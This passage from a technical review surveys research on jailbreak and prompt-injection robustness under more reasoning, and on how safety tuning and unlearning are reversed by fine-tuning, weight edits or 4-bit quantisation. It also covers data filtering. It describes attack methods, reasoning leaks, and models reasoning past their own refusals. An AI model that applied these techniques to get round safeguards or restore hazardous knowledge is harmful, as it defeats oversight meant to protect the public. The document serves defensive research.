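On the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001% of the computation used in pre-training cut GCG's success rate from 50% to under 10% at the same attack strength. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. For example, GCG was more successful against a spam classifier with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million.

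Attackers still had the advantage when both sides increased their computation. When the defender doubled the computation for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation to keep a 2% success rate. But the defender trains the model once, while these attacks started afresh on every input. The comparison therefore understates the attacker's total computation, unless one attack works on many inputs or attackers share what they find.

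The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, attacking very large models might eventually take more computation than defending them. In their experiments, however, training models against extra text near the end of a prompt gave little reliable protection, at any model size, when the attacker put the text at the beginning.

### Giving the same model more time to reason

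Letting the same model reason for longer is the most direct way to trade inference compute for robustness. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, without training the models against the attacks.

Longer reasoning helped most when the task had one clear right answer. In one test, the prompt contained a sum, a block of text and an instruction to ignore the block. The attacker wrote the block to try to make the model answer 42 whatever the sum was. The attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, and the same happened with instructions hidden in web pages.

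For harmful requests, more reasoning almost steadily improved the model's worst answers against 35 known jailbreaks. But an automated attacker that could revise its prompt up to 25 times succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute much of this second result to their grader. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request, and the model then gave general information that its rules allowed but the grader counted as harmful. For example, when asked how people plagiarised in the past, the model described copying without attribution. More reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it does not necessarily make the model's answer to an ambiguous question more likely to match the grader's view.

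Forty people also tried to jailbreak o1-preview without knowing which reasoning level it was using. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

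Attackers needed roughly twice as many attempts per success at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. Each level had only 20 successes, so the averages for the lowest and highest levels have standard errors of about 2 and 5 attempts, if the attempts were independent. The difference between these two averages is therefore probably real, but the differences among the middle three levels are too small to support a conclusion.

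Longer reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. Attacks also succeeded more often when a model reasoned for unusually long at a given setting, apparently because it was stuck in an unproductive loop. A provider can watch for both by counting tokens.

### When attackers can see the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they made it answer at once, and if it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

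More reasoning again helped against prompt injection. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the injected instructions with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. By the usual formula, this increase in reasoning raises the computation per query from about 6 TFLOPs to about 1,000. With more reasoning, models were also less likely to reveal a secret key in their instructions to users who tried to extract it.

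Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens, so longer reasoning gave no measurable extra protection. The test used plain requests without jailbreaks. The result fits the finding by Ri and colleagues that whether a model refuses is usually settled early in its reasoning.

These results are based only on the final answer. Many open-weight models and some commercial services also show users the reasoning, and longer reasoning gives harmful content more chances to appear. If each token has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the chance of at least one leak is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real tokens are not independent, but generating more of them cannot lower the chance of a leak.

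Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked the reasoning itself. As the limit rose, the share of prompt-injection tests in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed clean fell from about 90% to below 20%. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40%.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker injecting instructions usually cares about the final output, so a stray mention in the reasoning does little harm. But an attacker who wants a secret key or dangerous instructions can copy them from the reasoning, even if the final answer is a refusal.

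Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some models can also use outside software while they reason, so an attack can do damage before the model produces an answer to check. In a simulation of this with Phi-4-reasoning, resistance to unsafe software calls fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

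### Results from newer models

More recent tests also show large gains from higher reasoning effort on clear-cut tasks. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested whether AI agents would make the best purchase in a shop whose incentives steered them towards a worse one. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, but high effort brought no further gain.

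More reasoning can also make responses safer when the model has to work out that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested requests whose harmful meaning is clear only after combining pieces of a long text. Safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning, for a smaller gain. Refusal rates may have stayed flat in Wu and colleagues' experiments because their requests were openly harmful, so the model had less to work out.

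Higher effort helps much less against strong attacks. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write prompt injections and tested it on GPT-5.6 Terra. With one attempt, the attacks succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort and 17.6% at high effort. With ten attempts, the rates were 48.4% and 43.6%. The nine extra attempts raised the success rate far more than high effort lowered it. The researchers did not retrain the attacker for each setting, so the benefit of high effort might be even smaller against an attacker that adapted.

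Some attacks cancel the benefit of more reasoning. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Two of its jailbreaks succeeded more than 85% of the time at every level, and the one that produced the most harmful answers took over the model's reasoning process.

More reasoning can make some models easier to mislead and others harder. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) tested this with medical questions rather than jailbreaks, adding authoritative-sounding false statements to them. With more reasoning, the share of cases in which these statements misled the model fell from 39.6% to 36.1% for GPT-5.4, but rose from 61.7% to 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37.5% to 54.0% for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

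### How training and reasoning combine

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such differences arise because extra computation helps more when the attack resembles something in the model's training data. If a model cannot interpret an attacked input, reasoning for longer will not help it follow its safety instructions.

The researchers tested this with three models that answer questions about images. The attacker had the weights and altered the pixels step by step until the model misnamed an object's shape, colour or texture. To add computation, the researchers repeated a correct description of the object in the prompt as a reminder. The table shows the average number of steps an attack needed across 12 combinations of image and question.

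| Model | Adversarial training | Steps, no reminder | Steps, five reminders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The reminders raised the number of steps by a factor of 1.2 without adversarial training, 1.4 with a little and 2.5 with a lot. If training and extra computation worked separately, the factor should have been about the same for each model. When the researchers limited the attacker to smaller changes, closer to what the lightly trained model had seen, the reminders helped that model more, raising the number of steps from 18.8 to 27.2.

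A second experiment gives weaker support. The same models named objects, with and without step-by-step reasoning, in 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool an earlier chatbot. Reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points without adversarial training, 9.5 with light training and 11.0 with heavy training. McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the last two gains were statistically significant, but the first two gains differ by only six images.

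Attacks on images may be a poor guide to jailbreaks in text, where an attacker can change the meaning of a request instead of adding noise to it. Still, there is evidence from text that reasoning depends on safety training. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), models answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests before they were trained on reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and between 60% and 95% afterwards.

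Many of the failures occurred because the models' reasoning included arguments against refusing. In more than 85% of those cases, the reasoning had correctly identified the request as harmful. The models used more computation per query but became much less safe, because the new training had weakened their tendency to refuse requests they had identified as harmful.

Differences between current models also seem to matter more than the reasoning setting. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak. Yet it found no universal jailbreak (a prompt that works across many harmful requests) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models it first tested at only medium reasoning. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Grok models at their highest setting. These are commercial systems, so filters as well as training may explain the differences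 between them.

The amount of computation a model uses per query therefore predicts its robustness poorly. Training can make a model several times harder to jailbreak without adding computation per query. Multiplying the amount of reasoning a model does, however, does not always make it refuse more often. Extra reasoning is most worthwhile when the model already has good safety training, the rules are clear and attackers cannot see the reasoning.

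## Experiments that alter the weights

In the attacks described so far, the attacker leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for an input that gets past the defence. An attacker who can train the model can remove the defence instead. Like the developer's fine-tuning, this doesn't change inference cost.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed early on that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples was enough to suppress a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on common harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less, so a customer adapting a model for ordinary work could accidentally damage its safety training.

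*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) later measured both effects with StrongREJECT, which automatically scores a model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are. At the training settings that did the most damage, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 under deliberate attacks.

### Ten unrelated examples

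If unlearning removes the knowledge itself, it should survive further training better than refusals do. Łucki and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B by comparing two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with refusal training by DPO. They used the RMU model its developers had released, and they trained the NPO and DPO models themselves. They trained the DPO model to refuse only questions on WMDP's hazardous subjects, so all three defences had the same target.

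They then fine-tuned each model on between 5 and 1,000 texts from the forget set, the retain set or Wikipedia. The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The original model scored 64.4%, and guessing would score 25%. The last column gives the result of pruning, which sets a small share of the weights to zero.

| Defence | Before the attack | 10 retain-set texts | 5 forget-set texts | Pruning |
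| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 62.4 | 54.0 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 47.4 | 40.4 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 57.0 | 57.3 | 50.4 |

Fine-tuning on ten retain-set texts restored 92% of the accuracy lost to RMU, 80% of that lost to DPO and 66% of that lost to NPO. Scores on MMLU, a general test, fell by less than two points. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set texts restored all of the lost accuracy in all three models.

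For RMU, the recovery is about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273. Ten texts cannot contain 400 facts about dangerous biology, and the retain set excludes the hazardous material by definition. The model must have kept the knowledge, and the new training must have disabled whatever was suppressing it. Pruning supports the same conclusion. Setting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights to zero raised its accuracy by 24 points, and deleting weights cannot add knowledge.

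Resistance to prompts was a poor guide to resistance to weight changes. In Diamant and colleagues' tests, the best prompt attack on the same RMU model raised its score only from 31.7% to 36.4%. Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9% with a prompt optimised against the defence, but training on ten texts still recovered more.

NPO was the most robust method, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that it unlearns more deeply. But it lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU.

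### Retraining on separate facts

General biology might help a model work out some hazardous answers, which leaves a small doubt about the retain-set result. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that largely rules out this possibility.

They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine training the same model in a world where the correct answer was 1949, then unlearning the fact in both worlds. If unlearning has removed the fact, nobody can tell from the final weights which world a model came from. In symbols:

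I(U(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

*Y* denotes the correct answer, *θ* the weights after ordinary training, U the unlearning procedure, and I mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect 785 facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn them all. They retrain the model on 628 of the facts and test it on the other 157. If the test facts come back, they must have been in the weights, because the retraining facts do not contain them. The result is a recovery rate:

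recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

On Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate after retraining was at least 88% for knowledge the model had learned in pre-training. This held for RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers, at strengths that reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until that accuracy fell to 25%, retraining still recovered the facts about historical years.

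The formula does not correct for guessing, so 88% slightly overstates the recovery. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of 61.6%. That is 81% of the original margin over chance, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

As a control, Deeb and Roger tested a model on names and birth years that they had invented and it had never learned. After retraining on some of these facts, the model scored at most 31.2% on the rest, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the retraining facts taught it little or nothing about the test facts.

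The study's most encouraging result also came from the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger taught to the model by fine-tuning before applying the three unlearning methods. RMU again failed, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%. Guessing alone would give a rate of about 25% if the original model knew every answer, so these methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pre-training does.

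TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, also teaches its facts by fine-tuning, so a method that does well on it may fail on hazardous knowledge from pre-training. However, the evidence for this comes from a single set of birthdays.

A high recovery rate is strong evidence that a method hid the facts, but a low rate does not prove removal, because retraining on some facts might not bring back others if the method hid each one in a different part of the network. Deeb and Roger built a model that hid particular people's birthdays while still answering questions about others, and retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. They do not know how well this result carries over to hiding that arises naturally. The test suits separate facts better than skills such as programming, where learning one part helps with the rest.

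### Undoing an update and putting it back

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tried to make unlearning more precise. Their method, K-FADE, uses gradient ascent but corrects the direction of each step to limit the damage to other abilities:

new weights = *θ* + *η* G⁻¹**g**

Here **g** is the uncorrected direction and *η* is the step size. The matrix G describes how sensitive the model's answers on the retain set are to small changes in the weights. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the step most in directions that would disturb those answers. The full matrix would have one entry for every pair of weights, far too many to store, so K-FADE uses a compressed approximation.

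K-FADE lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the hazardous biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, about the same as RMU did, but changed the model's output on unrelated instructions only a little over half as much.

This precision did not make the unlearning durable. McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned models treated with K-FADE, RMU and ELM for 200 steps of eight texts each, and nearly all the lost accuracy returned. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles restored the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. K-FADE's unlearning held up best against the Wikipedia articles, but training on related biology papers reversed it. If each text had 500 tokens, the attack took about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, as much compute as answering 4,000 ordinary queries with the same model.

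A provider that keeps control of the weights has a cheap remedy. It can save the change that unlearning made to each weight and add it to the customer's fine-tuned model:

repaired weights = customer's weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

The addition takes at most one operation per weight, half as many as processing a single token, and adds no computation to later queries. It lowered the hazardous score again even when the customer had trained on the forget set itself, and K-FADE's saved change worked better than those of the other methods. The repair was only partial, though, and McKinney and colleagues measured it with direct questions. They did not try to jailbreak the repaired model or test customer training sets designed to survive the repair.

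The remedy is useless for open-weight models, because whoever does the fine-tuning decides whether to apply it. McKinney and colleagues say that K-FADE does not effectively defend open-weight models.

### Training against tampering

Some defences aim directly for tamper resistance. TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning during training, measures how badly the resulting model behaves, and adjusts the starting weights so that the same attack would be less effective. SEAM, a later method, tries to arrange the weights so that an update that makes harmful answers more likely also damages the model's ordinary abilities.

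TAR's developers say it is the first method to prove robust under their own rigorous testing. Outside tests have found such defences less robust than their developers report. Casper and colleagues note that papers introducing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, whereas the best result they know of from independent testers is resistance to several hundred training steps.

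Part of that gap may come from the units, because one step usually processes several examples. At eight examples per step, 300 steps use 2,400 examples. Hossain and colleagues, citing the same review, give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger. The rest seems to come from how widely testers search the fine-tuning settings. There are many, and a defence that blocks the ones its developers tried can fail at others. Deeb and Roger needed an unusually wide search to overcome RepNoise, a defence meant to prevent harmful fine-tuning. They then recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

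Hossain and colleagues made that search a standard part of testing. They ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, five of which had extra defences, including circuit breakers and TAR. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. They need this limit because a badly damaged model may comply with every request and still be of little use to an attacker.

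Every model did badly against at least one attack, with a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Circuit breakers, which had done well against prefilling and other prompt attacks, gave no clear protection here. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

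The researchers also applied seven defences themselves, following the settings in the original papers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR reduced the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79, but it had no effect on the other two models they tried. With four other defences, average scores were within 0.04 of those without a defence on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9% and still allowed average attack scores of at least 0.70.

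A further experiment by Hossain and colleagues helps explain how the original papers could have got better results. They limited the attack to 64 steps, made only 2% of the training data harmful, and tuned two of the defences against this weaker attack. Booster then cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR cut the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full attack, no version of either defence brought the score below 0.82. These defences may therefore help against a customer whose data contains a little harmful material, even though they fail against a determined attacker.

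Llama-3-70B-Instruct was no more resistant to tampering in this comparison than the 8-billion-weight version, although it uses nearly nine times as much computation per token. After training on just 64 harmful examples, the larger model scored 0.93 and the smaller one scored 0.83.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests TAR and SEAM on Llama-3.1-8B with an attack that edits the weights by a simple calculation, without any training. On three sets of harmful requests, the attack raised the success rate against SEAM from 0–2% to 73–96%. TAR did better, with the rate rising from 5% to 26% on one set and from 4% to 62% on another. On the third, the rate was already 29% without the attack, and the paper gives two different figures for the rate with it, 33% and 77%.

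Those rates count a request as a success if any of up to 96 versions of the edit works. A single random version succeeded against SEAM only 4% or 5% of the time. But an attacker who first tested the versions on other requests and kept the best ten got, on average, 85% of the full success rate. Kuo and colleagues propose adding this kind of edit to the training of future defences, which lowered success rates by 10% to 20% in their tests.

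### Rounding the weights

A user can also undo unlearning unintentionally by quantising the model (commonly from 16 bits per weight to 8 or 4) to make it cheaper to run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that 4-bit quantisation can restore much of what a model was supposed to forget.

Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

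Δ = (largest weight in the group) / 2^(*N*−1)

*N* is the number of bits. In the paper's illustration, the largest weight is 200, so the rounding step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5, both values round to 0 with 4 bits and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 3.1 and 4.7, so most of the change remains.

Some small changes move a weight across a rounding boundary, so *QUAIL* (2026) describes the loss as probabilistic. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two boundaries, a change of 1 alters its stored value 4% of the time with 4 bits and 64% of the time with 8 bits.

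Unlearning is vulnerable because developers keep its changes small to protect the model's other abilities. The learning rate controls the size of each update. In the benchmarks that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined, it peaks at 0.00001 or less. Ordinary training of Llama 3 8B used a rate 30 times higher.

The main tests used BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The table shows how closely each model's continuations of passages from the novels matched the original text, with 100 being a perfect match. "Standard" retain losses train on the retain set in the ordinary way, while "KL" losses penalise departures from the original model's predictions.

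| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, standard | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, standard | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, KL | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Quantising to 4 bits restored most of the unlearned text in three of the four models, while quantising to 8 bits had almost no effect. Two more advanced 4-bit techniques gave similar results on the news articles. The model trained without the novels did not improve when quantised, so quantisation does not create the knowledge.

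Quantisation largely turned the second unlearned model back into the original, restoring its ordinary abilities as well. Quantisation usually makes a model slightly worse, but here it raised the score on material the model was meant to retain from 33.7 to 51.3, about the same as the quantised original's 50.5.

The paper's main finding is that unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. These two percentages seem to have different baselines. The paper's example of a rise from 13% to 89% matches its table only if the 89% is a share of the knowledge the original model retained after quantisation. If both figures are measured against the full-precision original, the rise is from 13% to 76%. The same correction to the paper's scores for verbatim text and factual questions gives an average rise from about 23% to 62%, which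 is still a serious failure.

Larger changes to the weights survive rounding better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose SURE, which uses a higher learning rate but updates only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. For the model in the example, SURE reduced the 4-bit score for verbatim text from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also reduced the score on retained material from 51.3 to 35.5.

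Later papers report a better balance. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the changes in a low-rank adapter. With NPO on the novels, this raised the 4-bit score on retained material from 50.2 to 58.1. With MASC, the method from *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the 4-bit score for verbatim text from the novels was 0.9, compared with 14.0 for a model trained without them. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights that can shift slightly in any direction without bringing the knowledge back, and also reports less recovery at 4 bits.

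Quantisation is still a problem for unlearning methods in general. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that models quantised to 4 bits still tended to retain more of the forgotten material than those quantised to 8 bits. All these tests mainly concern books and news, and a method that survives quantisation may not survive deliberate fine-tuning.

Quantisation is the clearest case in which making a model cheaper to run also weakens a trained-in defence. The coarser rounding at 4 bits causes this, not the lower cost, since 8-bit quantisation also saves memory but leaves the unlearning almost intact. A provider that tests an unlearned model only at full precision and then serves a 4-bit version has not tested the model its customers use.

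### Could an attacker teach the knowledge afresh?

One objection to all these experiments is that recovery after fine-tuning is not a failure of unlearning, because unlearning was never meant to stop someone from teaching the model the same material again. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can train it on dangerous papers, and even a model that had truly forgotten their contents would learn them.

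The objection is fair when the attacker trains on the forget set. Łucki and colleagues accept that relearning is unavoidable, and argue only that recovery from five examples is disproportionately fast. That speed is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly a model that never had the knowledge would learn it. Deeb and Roger criticise tests based on relearning time for lacking that baseline.

New learning does not explain why models recover unlearned answers after fine-tuning on ten unrelated texts, Wikipedia articles or separate facts, or after their weights are rounded, because none of these supplies the missing answers. It also does little to explain the loss of refusals, since 64 examples are far too few to teach a model the range of subjects that harmful requests cover. Kuo and colleagues point out that pre-trained models already hold much of the relevant knowledge, so harmful fine-tuning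 often just removes the refusals.

An attacker can revive hidden knowledge by fine-tuning the model on a few harmless texts, which takes no expertise. To teach the model that knowledge afresh, the attacker must find the dangerous material, judge whether it is correct and prepare enough of it for training, which a novice may find harder than the fine-tuning itself.

It is unclear how much harder these defences make an attack that alters the weights. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they leave open whether obtaining the data is a meaningful obstacle. A novice could also download a model that someone else has altered, and many models with their refusals removed are already in circulation.

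Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require complete removal if the knowledge is hard enough to recover. But with the methods tested here, anyone who has the weights can still recover it easily. A model that never learned the material, because its developer filtered it out of the pre-training data, would give a fairer measure of what true removal would achieve.

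## Removing knowledge earlier: experiments and a mathematical limit

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology from training text, trained language models on it from scratch, and then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Filtering the text doesn't change a model's size or design, so these models need as much computation per token as models trained on unfiltered text.

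### Leaving the documents out

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructive and scientific material. The full filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms that another language model compiled from 24,453 papers related to hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept. A small classifier then determines which of the remaining documents to discard. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more of the terms.

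Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. By the usual formula, that is about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, enough to answer 23 million queries of 600 tokens with the same model, and about 500 times the computation for the circuit-breaker training described earlier. Developers can't filter the training data of a model they have already trained, so correcting a mistake in the filter means training the model again.

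O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer every time scores 46%, well above chance, on the biology questions in WMDP, the usual test of hazardous knowledge. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also wrote a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version but above chance on the 868 multiple-choice questions, where circuit breakers lowered the score further than filtering did. Filtering caused no visible loss of general ability.

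### How much fine-tuning the filtered models resisted

The main attack fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, over about 10,000 updates. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one afterwards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, although it quickly undid circuit breakers. In the previous section's experiments, fine-tuning on ten unrelated texts restored most of what unlearning had hidden. The filtered models did not recover in this way, which is good evidence that they had no comparable hidden knowledge.

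*Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, counts a model as tamper-resistant if its score stays below that of the unfiltered model after the attack, so the filtered models could learn from the papers and still pass. EleutherAI does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

The attack used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 0.06% of the computation for the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50.

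O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the greater obstacle. The attack used a ready-made collection of papers from the WMDP project, and they estimate that assembling good data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Truly dangerous material may be even harder to collect. But they say nobody has a good understanding of how the effort spent on such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

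### What filtering cannot prevent

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breakers largely stopped this, so the two defences complement each other. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

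The researchers point out that someone who can search for the right document may not need a model to read it. This is a fair reply when one abstract contains the whole answer, but it is weaker when the attacker needs a model to combine many documents or solve problems along the way. The test did not measure those uses.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that a model needs particular documents to learn a precise scientific fact, but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from almost any text. If so, filtering can't replace refusal training.

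Teaching the models false biology did not help either. The researchers had another model rewrite the hazardous papers to contain errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the rewritten papers still taught them how to exploit the test.

### Filtering individual tokens

A mostly harmless document may contain a few hazardous sentences, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

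The placeholder version worked better. The largest model trained with it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computation.

Fine-tuning on medical papers closed the gap far more quickly than one would expect from those numbers. To match the unfiltered model, the largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. The factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learned from general text, so it is a poor guide to how much training on medical text alone an attacker would need to teach it the subject.

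Removing medical knowledge through token filtering did not make the model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The placeholder version of the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

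### Training against the removed documents

A developer can also use the discarded documents as examples of what not to learn. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then made one gradient-ascent update on the most medical of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary updates. This adds about 2% to the number of training updates and no computation at inference.

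The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The RMU models had also undergone document filtering, so the RMU column shows what unlearning adds to filtering.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | DETER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
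| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER raised the requirement twentyfold for the largest model, and its advantage grew with model size. But 100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel, and every defence in the table failed within two million tokens, which is only 0.01% of the largest model's training data.

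The two studies measured different things, which may explain why these numbers look much worse than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Predicting the next word of a medical paper depends partly on style, which a model can learn from a few papers, while answering a quiz on specific facts requires knowing them. Glarou and Jaggi's results fit this explanation, since the larger DETER models still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered ones after much longer fine-tuning. Their study used one training run per model, and no model had much more than a billion weights.

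Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that predict the amino acids in proteins as a language model predicts words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or about $80 of compute. Collecting the data for fine-tuning is a smaller obstacle here, because the sequences come from a public database.

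Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason why publishing weights is acceptable, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the protein study.

It is unclear whether filtered knowledge will be easier or harder to restore in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the fine-tuning needed to undo filtering became a smaller share of the original training as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite when the task was predicting protein sequences.

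### Storing knowledge where a developer can remove it

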